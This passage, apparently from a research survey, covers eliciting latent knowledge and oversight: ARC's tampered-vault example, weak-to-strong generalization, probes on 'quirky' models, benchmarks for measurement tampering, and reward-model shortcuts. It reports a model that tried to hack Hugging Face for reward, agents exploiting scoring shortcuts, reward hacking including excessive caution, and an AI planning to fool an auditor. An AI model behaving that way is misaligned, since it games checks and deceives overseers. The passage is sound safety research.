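Even if the two-headed model worked perfectly, developers would need something to break the tie. Christiano suggested using two sources of labels. In the vault example, ordinary labelers might watch the video and answer questions about it, while a more careful process might compare several cameras, question witnesses and use AI assistants. The agreement test would use only scenes where ordinary labelers are right. The full training set would add perhaps a tenth as many scenes where they are wrong and the careful process has corrected their answers.

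As with any corrected labels, this rules out only a reporter that simulates the ordinary labelers. Suppose one that simulates the careful process takes 2,000 bits. In an ordinary learner it would easily beat the 10,000-bit translator. In the two-headed model, the totals are different:

| Head that gives the answers | Head it must agree with | Bits for both heads | Bits saved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
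| Direct translator | Simulator of ordinary labelers | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |
| Simulator of the careful process | The same simulator | 2,000 | 0 | N + 2,000 |
| Simulator of the careful process | Simulator of ordinary labelers | At least 2,000 | Less than 1,000, if the plan works | More than N + 1,000 |

The translator beats the simulator of the careful process alone by 1,000 bits. It also beats the combination in the last row if agreement between the two simulators is unsurprising. This seems plausible because the careful process usually confirms the ordinary answer. Christiano's argument also requires the careful process to be harder to simulate than the ordinary one. AI assistants might make it harder, since a model cannot easily simulate other models as large as itself. He called this set of assumptions "somewhat-heroic".

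Several prize entrants proposed using a series of increasingly careful evaluators, hoping that a model would extrapolate from them to the truth. The judges objected that if the best evaluator in training was number 5, the model might learn to simulate number 6 and miss whatever tampering number 6 would miss. Developers could label each judgment with its evaluator's number and then ask for evaluator 100's judgment. But no evaluator 100 produced any labels, so the model might treat the request as a mistake in the data.

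*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model on oversight of varying quality, then tries to draw on what the model knows about an "ideal" evaluator. This could improve on the best evaluator in the training data if the model already has a good concept of ideal judgment. The labels alone still cannot show whether the model is using that concept or simulating a slightly better evaluator.

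### Letting people judge the hypotheses

Imitative generalization takes the choice between rules away from the network's own preferences. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes Christiano's diagnosis that neural networks use the "wrong universal prior", one that does not capture what people believe. He proposed searching for a hypothesis z, written in a form that people can read, that maximizes

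log(how plausible people find z) + log(probability of the labels if people assume z)

In the quiz about capitals, the rules "the longer answer is correct" and "the correct answer names the capital" fit all 1,000 labels, so the second term is the same for both. If people consider the rule about capitals a million times more plausible, it is favored by a factor of a million, however short the length rule is, and the developers would not need any examples in which the shorter answer is correct.

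For the vault, z might be a long account of how the building works, including the fact that accessing a certain memory location corrupts the camera. People who had read it could recognize tampering that would otherwise fool them. The model would learn to give the answers these readers would give.

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* calls the idea "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". The parts of a long account can affect one another, so people can't judge its plausibility by rating each part separately. They might instead judge whether a change makes the whole account more plausible.

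The bigger difficulty is that people may not be able to understand the hypothesis that predicts best. It could be "run this physics simulation", which would forecast the video well but would not reveal where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues would then need a truthful reporter for the simulation, which is the problem they started with. Imitative generalization is therefore much better suited to the quiz, where people can understand both rules, than to a predictor whose reasoning they cannot follow.

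### Constructed objections and observed failures

Nearly all the objections to these penalties rely on constructed worst cases, such as the careful robber, the reporter that recognizes its own predictor, and the people with rocks for brains. These cases show that a method could fail, but not that it usually will. When ARC announced the prize, it said such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

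The pattern behind many of the objections is better supported. When ARC looked for a flaw in a proposal, it often imagined a model that does whatever minimizes the training loss. *Returning to ARC*, which Christiano wrote after he came back to lead the organization in 2026, argues that recent evidence has made a similar failure look more likely. In this failure, models trained against bad behavior still seek reward but try harder to avoid penalties. Christiano mentions a model that tried to hack into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get reward. That model was an agent carrying out tasks, so the incident is not evidence that reporters learn to simulate people. But it is a good reason to expect a capable model to exploit a flawed penalty if training rewards doing so.

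Because the objections depend on different assumptions, Christiano and colleagues would combine penalties in practice. They would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter predicted tampering. A reporter that predicts tampering when people would see nothing wrong is probably not simulating them. If each of 10 reporters had an independent 20 percent chance of being truthful, there would be an 89 percent chance that at least one was. The real chance could be much lower, because one flaw might affect all of them. The method also fails if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another.

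### From penalties to explanations

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most interested in examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. A translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's own variables are, while a simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that a person would accept. If developers could trace these causes, they could penalize the second kind of consistency even when both reporters gave identical answers in training.

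ARC's recent work addresses the more basic problem of explaining what a network computes. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to record structure as training adds it to a model, and to use that structure to estimate the model's behavior without relying on test runs. Researchers would then estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure and train the model to reduce that probability. If a failure happens once in a billion cases, a million test runs have about a 0.1 percent chance of revealing it. An estimate based on the model's structure might reveal it without an example of the failure.

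If this worked for a reporter, developers could find out why its answers were accurate in training and predict when they would stop being accurate. Christiano thinks the approach depends on two assumptions. He considers it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding such explanations is practical. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Developers could also use explanations to penalize a reporter based on what causes its consistency, but ARC has spent little time on this recently because finding explanations is probably the harder step.

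Other groups are working on questions that are easier to check. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan at the research organization Transluce to train a model on many experiments on another AI system. The model would answer questions such as whether the system has an objective it would not admit to, and help turn each question into a test. This approach needs fewer human judgments, but it depends on the answer showing up in some experiment, so a robber who leaves no observable trace would still be a problem.

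In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic chose problems such as deception for a study of automated alignment research, partly because public benchmarks could measure success. They contrasted these problems with eliciting a model's latent knowledge, which they described as hard to supervise. An automated researcher could propose a penalty that seems to produce truthful reporters, and reviewers might not notice that the reporters only say what the reviewers already believe.

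## Experiments on whether learners copy their supervisors' errors

Most objections to penalties on reporters rely on imagined models. Researchers can test real models by training them on labels that contain mistakes, then comparing their answers with the correct ones. Where a label is wrong, the model's answer shows whether it learned the intended rule or one that reproduces the mistake. The best-known experiments date from 2023, and later work suggests some of their results are less general than they first appeared.

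### Strong students and weak supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model in place of a human supervisor. They trained this model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then trained a much stronger model, the student, on those labels. To find out what the student could do at its best, they trained another copy of it on correct answers. Their measure of success was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

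gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the student 70 percent, and the copy trained on correct answers 80 percent, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the copy. A student that reproduced every one of the supervisor's labels would be right 60 percent of the time and recover none of it.

The models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and the largest used about 10 million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest. Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but the size of the gain depended on the task:

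| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Change that helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20 percent with very weak supervisors, often over 50 percent for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40 percent for some closely matched pairs | Training a series of models of increasing size |
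| Predicting preferences between ChatGPT responses | About 10 percent, almost never over 20 percent | Further pretraining on the responses, without the preferences |

The last row matters most for oversight because its student is a reward model. That student recovered the least, and Burns and colleagues did not know why reward models did so much worse than models answering language questions.

### How often students repeated the errors

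The students copied some mistakes. They typically agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. If a supervisor is right 70 percent of the time and a student agrees with it 80 percent of the time, the student must repeat at least a third of the supervisor's errors.

Larger students repeated fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit them. Students copied more errors as training went on. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on language questions and 5 more on reward modeling, but Burns and colleagues needed the correct answers to find the peak.

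This pattern suggests that the truth was the simpler rule for these students and that the supervisor's errors took longer to learn. As with predictable mistakes in a reporter's labels, students given enough data should learn to copy the errors. If 30 percent of the labels are predictably wrong, copying the errors saves about 0.88 bits per example, or 8,800 bits over 10,000 examples. If a student needs more extra bits than that to describe how a smaller network fails, it should still learn the truth.

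Burns and colleagues tried two ordinary simplicity penalties, stronger weight decay and restricting training to small, low-rank changes to the weights, but neither gave a significant improvement. They suggest that regularization could matter more when the student can easily imitate its supervisor.

A different addition to the loss worked much better on language questions:

(1 − α) × (loss on the supervisor's labels) + α × (loss on the student's own answers, rounded to yes or no)

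For the largest students, α rose to 0.75. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this change raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent, mainly because the student copied fewer errors. The change favors whatever answer the student already leans toward, so it helps only if pretraining has made the student lean toward the true answer rather than the supervisor's mistake.

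### When the errors are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues also varied the kind of error while keeping the number of errors the same. In one test, the supervisor was a probe that used some of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce the probe's errors exactly. The student ended up barely more accurate than the probe. When the researchers instead flipped labels at random, the student became much more accurate than the labels it was trained on, because random errors have no pattern to learn.

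In the most extreme test, every prompt included a sentence stating the supervisor's answer, so the student could imitate its supervisor by copying one word. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20 percent to 0.2 percent without the confidence term, and from about 80 percent to 5 percent with it.

The main results therefore depend on an unusual feature of the setup, which is that nobody had trained the students to predict the answers of small language models. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say. Burns and colleagues warn that this may make human errors easier to imitate, which would make models more likely to learn the human simulator than these experiments suggest.

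They also warn that the truth may have been unusually easy to find, because the pretraining text probably contained many similar questions with human answers. To test whether students need such answers, they used image models pretrained on unlabeled pictures. An older network that was right 56.6 percent of the time supervised a model that could reach 74.9 percent. The student reached 64.2 percent, recovering about 42 percent of the gap. A student can therefore outperform its supervisor without having seen labeled answers in pretraining.

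### Later theory and a retest

Several theorists have since tied the student's gain to how much it disagrees with its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the relationship, which Charikar and colleagues introduced in 2024, as

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit, plus a leftover term ε. Misfit is the discrepancy between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels. With a supervisor's error of 0.30, a misfit of 0.12 and an ε of 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.20. A student that fits the labels perfectly has no misfit, so the bound guarantees no improvement over the supervisor. Disagreeing with the supervisor does not by itself make the student more accurate. These analyses often assume that the student can represent the correct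 rule, and a student that disagrees because it has learned some other shortcut may have a large ε.

There are several explanations for why a student fails to fit its supervisor's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups earlier ones under greater student capacity, different regularization, and early stopping. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point to what the student learned in pretraining. They tested hundreds of checkpoints (copies of language models saved during pretraining) and found that the ability to outperform a weak supervisor emerged abruptly as pretraining progressed. Their theory predicts that the student improves at first and then levels off at a limit set by the supervisor's bias. This fits the view that a pretrained student needs little information to specify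 the truth, so the labels are needed only to identify it.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 retest at Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on the task of predicting which chat response people prefer, but the best method recovered only 23 percent of the gap. A team of nine AI agents then worked on the same problem for a combined 800 hours and recovered 97 percent.

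One of the agents' methods used description length directly. It treated the half of the labels that the supervisor was most confident about as the most compressible, trained on those first, and then trained more gently on all the labels. It recovered 68 percent of the gap.

The agents that achieved the 97 percent result could submit predictions as often as they liked and have them scored against the correct answers. Developers would not have those answers for questions nobody can answer. The agents also found shortcuts. On math problems, for example, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, which let them score well without learning from the supervisor. Wen and colleagues therefore ran the main search on the chat task, which was harder to exploit. The agents' best method also worked on separate math and coding datasets. When the researchers tried another of the agents'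 leading methods on a production-scale model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was only half a point, which was within the noise.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

A model's internal state may still reflect the truth after training has made its output wrong. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by training eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In one set, Bob calls a city the capital of its region whenever it is the region's largest city. In another, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

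The researchers then trained linear probes, which compute a score from a weighted sum of a model's activations, on Alice's prompts alone. The rules "report the correct answer" and "report what the model will output" fit those examples equally well, but they give different answers on Bob's prompts whenever Bob is wrong.

Most probes followed the truth. The best method compared the model's activations after each of the two possible answers and recovered 89 percent of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The same method recovered 75 percent of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers scored 0.53 on this test, and one trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87.

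The results behind these averages varied widely by subject. The best method recovered 92 percent of the gap on review sentiment but only 40 percent on science questions. Its score on capital cities was negative, but that is weak evidence against it because the models had barely learned Bob's mistake, which left almost no gap to recover.

For most of these probes, "report the correct answer" was evidently easier to learn than "report what the model will output". But when Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Bob's prompts with Bob's labels, those probes did not follow the model's output on Alice's prompts either. The probes seem to have learned a feature that works the same way whether the prompt names Alice or Bob, and such a feature could track a mistake as easily as the truth.

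### Why middle layers did better

A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers, and the last one feeds directly into its output. Probes on the middle layers usually followed the truth on Bob's prompts, but some probes on late layers followed the model's output. This is probably because the model works out the correct answer first and then adjusts it for Bob. Late layers have to represent the answer the model is about to give, so a probe there can find that answer as easily as the true one.

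The two rules agree on Alice's prompts, so accuracy there does not show which layer is safe. Mallen and colleagues instead chose the earliest layer whose probe had at least 95 percent of the best layer's advantage over guessing. If the best layer's probe has an AUROC of 0.90 on Alice's prompts, they would choose the first layer whose probe reaches 0.88. This method requires no examples of Bob's mistakes. The layer's effect also shows how much the simplest rule depends on the language of description, because changing the layer can change which rule the probe learns even when the labels and type of probe stay the same.

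The setup probably made the truth easier to find than it would be in practice. The researchers had trained the models to answer correctly for Alice, and a single word determined when the models should make mistakes. The training had changed the models' weights only slightly. When it could change all the weights, the share of the gap that the best method closed in the harder test fell from 76 to 69 percent. For one model, varying the wording of the questions reduced the average share closed across all methods from 63 to 41 percent, mostly because probes trained without labels stopped working.

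A follow-up study supports the suspicion that some of the original results were too easy to obtain. Mallen and colleagues had also built detectors, trained only on Alice's prompts, that flagged Bob's as unusual with an AUROC of 0.95. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that the detectors were partly recognizing the name. They replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each and tested the detectors on names absent from their training data. Detection got worse, or no better, on all but one set of questions. No detector worked across all models and tasks, and for one model many scores outside arithmetic were close to chance.

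Johnston and colleagues also observed that the models often learned to answer correctly before they learned Bob's mistakes. This is consistent with the idea that the mistakes are a late addition to a computation that already contains the true answer. But if a model learned from human text that people hold a false belief, it might not represent the true answer anywhere.

### Detecting tampered measurements

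In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned the story of the guarded diamond into a test. They generated short computer programs in which a protector and a robber act on a vault. Three measurements check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether a printed list of them includes a diamond. In a trusted set of programs, the measurements are always right. In an untrusted set, some programs remove the diamond but make all three measurements indicate that it is still there.

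The learner sees every measurement but no correct labels for the untrusted programs. A good detector should give higher scores to programs that really keep the diamond than to those that only appear to. The researchers built three other datasets with the same structure:

| Dataset | Case that looks fine but is not | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond programs | The robber takes the diamond and all three measurements are wrong | Four techniques beat simple training |
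| Stories about an AI system with a profit target | The system plans to fool the auditor | Several probes beat simple training but fell well short of a probe trained on correct labels |
| Edited texts | Unrelated edits produce the expected signs | The best probe beat simple training but stayed well below that ceiling |
| Computer functions | A wrong function passes every test | No technique beat simple training |

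Simple training here means training on the trusted cases or on the measurements themselves. Roger and colleagues expected the trusted cases to be enough when the truth is easier to compute than whether all the measurements will look fine. Training on them clearly failed for the stories. Some probes trained on trusted stories had an AUROC well below 0.5, so the rule that was easiest to learn from trustworthy labels did worse than chance and tended to score the deceptive plans above the successful ones. A probe that simply predicted the measurements would have scored about 0.5.

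In this experiment, unlike in Mallen and colleagues' main test, the probes had a wrong feature available that was easy to learn. Roger and colleagues had already trained the underlying model to predict the measurements, so its activations were certain to contain a feature for "all the measurements look fine". One technique removed that feature before training the probe. Another, which did best on the stories, used cases where the measurements disagreed. Disagreement suggests that someone tried to tamper and partly failed, so a probe that learns to recognize these cases may also recognize successful tampering. This technique would have trouble with tampering that never leaves a trace, and the edited texts and the functions contain no strong evidence of failed tampering.

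The diamond programs may have made the truth easier to find than real tampering would. To predict the measurements, a model probably has to keep track of what is in the vault, so it likely computes whether the diamond is present as an intermediate step. The programs also came from only about a hundred handwritten templates. An AI system rewarded for good measurements might learn to evade the detectors, but nobody trained a model to do this. Roger and colleagues expected their simple techniques to fail seriously in some important cases.

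### From easy questions to hard ones

Clymer and colleagues' results on visual puzzles gave some hope that training on easy questions carries over to hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that language models trained on easy questions often did as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. They concluded that easy data can be the better choice, because hard data cost more and contain more wrong labels.

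Burns and colleagues had less success with chess. Training a model on correctly labeled easy puzzles raised its average score, but on the hardest puzzles it did about as well as before training or slightly worse. The training had not made the model apply all of its ability to the hard puzzles.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that earlier tests were too favorable because they rarely included a feature that stood out to the model more than the truth. They tested probes trained on easy questions, such as whether one number is larger than another, and methods that use no labels. Each method had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a math problem. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points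 for most methods. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense lowered it by less than 2.

Another test used statements by politicians and others that could be sorted by factual accuracy or political leaning. Even when prompted about accuracy, nearly all the methods made predictions that matched political leaning better. The experiment did not measure description length, but political leaning was apparently easier for these methods to find in the model.

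A concept can also be too obscure to find. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked a language model to judge which of two poems was better. Their method uses no human labels and instead searches for labels that the model finds consistent and predictable. It did no better than guessing. The intended rule was very short in English, but nothing in the model's idea of a good poem suggested it. A few labeled examples would reveal the rule. But Canavan and colleagues warn that when people cannot tell which answers are true, a method could follow the wrong concept for a long time before anyone noticed.

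## What reward models learn and what compressing them changes

Many features besides quality help predict which response raters prefer. Researchers have measured several of these features and tried to remove their influence on reward models, sometimes by compressing the model's representation of each response. Compression helps, but it can't remove a shortcut that predicts the labels as well as quality does.

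### Fitting scores to comparisons

For each training pair, a reward model's loss is

−ln P(raters prefer the chosen response)

where the Bradley–Terry model computes the probability from the gap between the two scores. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal, it is 0.69, and if the rejected response scores 2 points higher, it is 2.13. Training lowers the average loss.

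Because only the gaps matter, many scoring rules fit the same pairs equally well. In the quiz about capitals, suppose a reward model gives some points for a correct answer and some for a long one:

| Points for a correct answer | Points for a long answer | Gap on every training pair | Gap when the correct answer is the short one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 |

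All three rules have a loss of 0.018 on every training pair. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out a further problem, which is that the size of the gaps matters when developers train a language model on the scores. The standard method moves the probability of each response toward

(original probability) × e^(score/β)

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets how strongly training holds the language model to its original behavior. If two responses start out equally likely and β is 1, a gap of 1 makes the trained model choose the higher-scoring response 73 percent of the time, and a gap of 3 makes it do so 95 percent of the time. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair identically and still produce different language models.

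### Length, style and agreement

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) treats length, tone and agreement with the user as shortcuts that one method should be able to correct together.

Length is the best-known case. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trained an ordinary reward model on a dataset in which the preferred responses averaged about 84 tokens shorter than the rejected ones. On a separate benchmark, the model's scores still rose with length (correlation 0.533). Longer responses often contain more useful detail, so some of this correlation may reflect better responses. The rest may come from the language model it was built on, as the differences in values between reward models built on Llama and Gemma did.

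A small share of misleading examples can be enough to teach a reward model to prefer certain formatting. Li and colleagues added about 500 pairs in which the preferred response differed from the other only in using bold type, and about 1,000 in which it differed only in using lists. Together these made up 2.1 percent of the training data, and the model could fit them only by learning to reward formatting. The resulting model preferred bold responses 89 percent of the time and lists 92.5 percent, while an unbiased model would be near 50 percent.

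Style also misleads newer reward models. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three open reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong responses. The models chose correctly on 78 to 89 percent of the easy pairs, but on the hard pairs, where style favors the wrong response, they scored 47 to 55 percent, about the same as guessing.

To test whether a reward model would favor agreement with the user, Li and colleagues inserted the phrase "Yes, you are right" into 80 percent of their training pairs. In 70 percent of those pairs, the phrase went into the preferred response, and in the rest it went into the rejected one. An ordinary reward model trained on this data was 86.4 percent accurate on unaltered test pairs, but 79.7 percent accurate when they added the phrase to the worse response.

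### Following instructions or resembling familiar text

Clymer and colleagues built 69 distribution shifts to test whether reward models learn to judge how well a response follows instructions. After training only on Python programming problems, their main model, a LLaMA with 30 billion parameters, picked the better answer to US history questions 84 percent of the time, as if it had learned a general idea of following instructions.

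Tests designed to separate instruction-following from the features that usually accompany it suggested otherwise. After training on ordinary instructions, the model preferred disobedient responses when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. It also preferred accurate answers when the instructions asked for inaccurate ones, and it preferred answers that repeated common human misconceptions.

The reward model chose the response that followed the instructions on only 66 percent of test examples. A cruder rule, preferring the response with lower perplexity under the original language model, matched its choices on 70 percent. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text.

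Clymer and colleagues tested whether the reward model had learned low perplexity as a shortcut from its training data. If it had, models trained on data where the shortcut worked well should have followed it more closely, but the correlation was only 0.2. They suggest instead that training picks up features common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable persona, though they consider their evidence weak. Their explanation fits the idea that pretraining makes some rules much easier to learn than others.

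The GENIES benchmark consists of the 15 hardest shifts. The best of the seven methods tested finds the difference between the model's average activations for good and bad responses, and scores new responses along that direction. On data like its training data, it was less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning (86 versus 94 percent), but it generalized better. Even so, its accuracy was near or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts. These models are far weaker than today's, but larger ones did no better on average on the tests designed to expose wrong rules, so size alone may not solve the problem.

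### The case that judging is easier than generating

Some researchers expect reward models to generalize better than the language models they train. Checking a solution, such as a mathematical proof, often takes much less work than finding one, and people are usually better at recognizing a good outcome than at bringing one about. A reward model may be only a small layer on top of a language model that has already learned a great deal about human values from text. It can also give a low score when its estimate is uncertain, whereas a system that acts has to take some risks to find out what works.

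These are good reasons to think that a language model contains what it needs to judge well, but they don't determine which of its concepts training will connect to the score. Checking a proof is easier than writing one, but comparing the lengths of two proofs is even easier. Caution also helps only where the reward model is uncertain, and one that has learned the length rule can be very confident that a long wrong answer is good.

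Clymer and colleagues note that, because of reward hacking, a reward model used for training also has to generalize well in the worst case, not just judge better on average.

### An information bottleneck

If a reward model learns shortcuts because it can use everything about a response, developers could limit what reaches the part that computes the score. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) do this with an information bottleneck. The reward model first turns the responses X into a compressed code S, then uses only S to predict the preference Y. Training tries to maximize

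I(S; Y) − β × I(X; S | Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards a code that predicts the preference. The second penalizes whatever else the code reveals about the responses. Here β sets the strength of that penalty.

Exact mutual information is too hard to compute for long texts, so the researchers use an approximation. For each response, the network outputs a set of bell curves, each with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and draws one number from each curve. These numbers are the code, and a small second network turns them into a score. Training adds β times the following penalty for each number to the Bradley–Terry loss:

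(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) / 2

A number with μ = 0 and σ = 1 incurs no penalty, but it is pure noise and gives the second network no information about the response. The penalty rises to about 2.3 when μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, so training keeps the number informative only if doing so improves the predictions enough.

This penalty applies to the information the code carries about each response, whereas description length counts the bits needed to specify the rule, so the two can favor different rules. In the quiz, a code for correctness needs only one bit per answer, even if the network needs a large table of capitals to compute it. A code for length may need several bits, because the network encodes each answer separately and the two lengths may be close. The bottleneck could therefore favor the correctness rule, even though its description is much longer.

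But suppose every correct answer in the training data has at least 100 words and every wrong answer has fewer. One bit recording whether an answer reaches 100 words then predicts every label. On the training data, this bit is identical to one recording correctness, so the bottleneck favors neither. A shortcut that predicts the labels perfectly can therefore survive any compression that leaves the labels predictable.

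### What the bottleneck achieved

In the original experiments, a reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters and labeled pairs of responses. The researchers trained much smaller reward models on these labels, in one version after reversing a quarter of them. They then trained a language model on each small reward model's scores. With an ordinary reward model, those scores kept rising late in training while the larger model's scores fell. With InfoRM, both kept rising, with or without the reversed labels. But because the labels were reversed at random, they were easier to ignore than a shortcut would be.

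The extended study, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), covers four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On test pairs similar to the training data, InfoRM and ordinary reward models had about the same accuracy in most comparisons. On the RewardBench benchmark, whose pairs differ from the training data, InfoRM raised accuracy from 64.9 to 68.7 percent for Llama 2 and from 77.3 to 78.5 percent for Qwen 2.5. The bottleneck therefore modestly improved generalization.

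The researchers also used GPT-4 to compare the language models trained with each reward model. On helpfulness prompts, the Llama 2 model trained with InfoRM won 58.5 percent of comparisons against the one trained with an ordinary reward model and lost 13.9 percent. InfoRM also beat the ordinary reward model on harmlessness, but its advantage mostly disappeared when the ordinary method included the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model. Against the ordinary method with this penalty, InfoRM won 29.7 percent of harmlessness comparisons with Qwen 2.5 and lost 37.8 percent.

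InfoRM's results on harmlessness also declined late in training, which Miao and colleagues interpret as leftover reward hacking. They list excessive caution as a common form of reward hacking. Raters choosing the less harmful response may often choose the more cautious one, so caution would help predict their labels and the bottleneck would tend to keep it. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not establish it.

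Compression also helped reveal reward hacking. Responses that GPT-4 identified as hacking had codes far from those of the original language model's responses, but an ordinary reward model did not reliably show this pattern. Miao and colleagues penalized this distance, which reduced the remaining hacking. The penalty keeps responses close to the kind that the reward model can judge, but it doesn't correct the rule the reward model has learned.

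### Removing a bias by name

Li and colleagues argue that general compression "cannot guarantee the mitigation of inductive biases" because its objective has no term for any particular bias. Their method, called DIR, adds one. It maximizes

I(predicted preference; responses) − λ × I(predicted preference; named attribute)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For length, a small classifier reads the difference between the reward model's internal states for the two responses and guesses whether the preferred response is longer. Training then changes the internal states so that they give the classifier less information.

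DIR reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.533 to 0.468, which was the lowest of any method compared but still substantial. A Llama 3.1 model trained on DIR's scores averaged 66.2 percent across nine benchmarks, compared with 62.8 percent for InfoRM. Subtracting a fixed amount from the score for each token gave an average of 61.4 percent, and math accuracy fell from 83.9 percent before training to 76.0 percent.

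When "Yes, you are right" was in 80 percent of the training pairs, the ordinary reward model was 79.7 percent accurate on the misleading test pairs, compared with 84.0 percent for InfoRM and 86.2 percent for DIR. The bottleneck therefore weakened this shortcut even though nobody had specified it. But the phrase was in the worse response 30 percent of the time, so a model could ignore it without losing much accuracy. This experiment doesn't test the argument that a perfectly predictive shortcut would survive compression.

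DIR would not help with the quiz. The preferred answer is always longer, so the classifier can predict "longer" every time without using the internal states. The penalty is then zero whichever rule the reward model has learned.

Naming more biases can also mean that each one shrinks less. In a version with the phrase in 40 percent of pairs, penalizing only length reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.48 to 0.42. Penalizing only agreement raised accuracy on the misleading pairs from 82.6 to 88.6 percent. Penalizing both gave a correlation of 0.44 and an accuracy of 84.4 percent.

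Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, object that developers cannot anticipate every feature a language model might exploit, and propose a method that needs no list of biases. It splits the compressed code in two, computes the score from one part, and trains the other part to contain nothing that predicts the preference. But the labels alone determine this split. In the quiz, length predicts every label, so it could easily end up in the part used to compute the score.

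*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) favors responses from which a decoder can reconstruct the prompt, instead of penalizing biases. A response that addresses the request should reveal what the request was. This method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2 to 86.8 percent. It needs exceptions, because a proper refusal of a dangerous request can look off topic. It would also help little with the quiz, where the right and wrong answers both address the question.

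### Giving less weight to suspicious pairs

DynaCF, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, looks for pairs that encourage shortcuts. Before training, simple rules rewrite each preferred response to remove features such as formatting and wordiness while keeping its content. During training, the method compares the reward model's gap for the original pair with its gap for the rewritten one. A large change suggests that the model is relying on surface features, so the pair gets less weight:

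weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

The sensitivity is the average change in the gap, plus a penalty if the rewriting reverses the preference. If removing the formatting shrinks a gap from 2.0 to 1.4, the sensitivity is 0.6 and the pair gets a weight of 0.4.

On RM-Bench's hard pairs, DynaCF raised accuracy from 41.3 to 50.0 percent for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 49.8 to 54.4 percent for one with 8 billion. These gains are useful, but the smaller model still does no better than guessing. Measuring sensitivity only once, before training, reduced the smaller model's accuracy to 38.5 percent, because the model had not yet developed the shortcuts that the method was supposed to detect.

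DynaCF can shift weight toward better pairs only if the dataset contains some. In the quiz, a reward model that had learned the length rule could be equally sensitive to length on all 1,000 pairs. DynaCF would then reduce every weight by the same amount, and the length rule would fit as well as before. DynaCF uses the shortened answers only to set the weights. They would be more useful as new training pairs, because a short correct answer should still beat a long wrong one.

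### When a correction moves the bias

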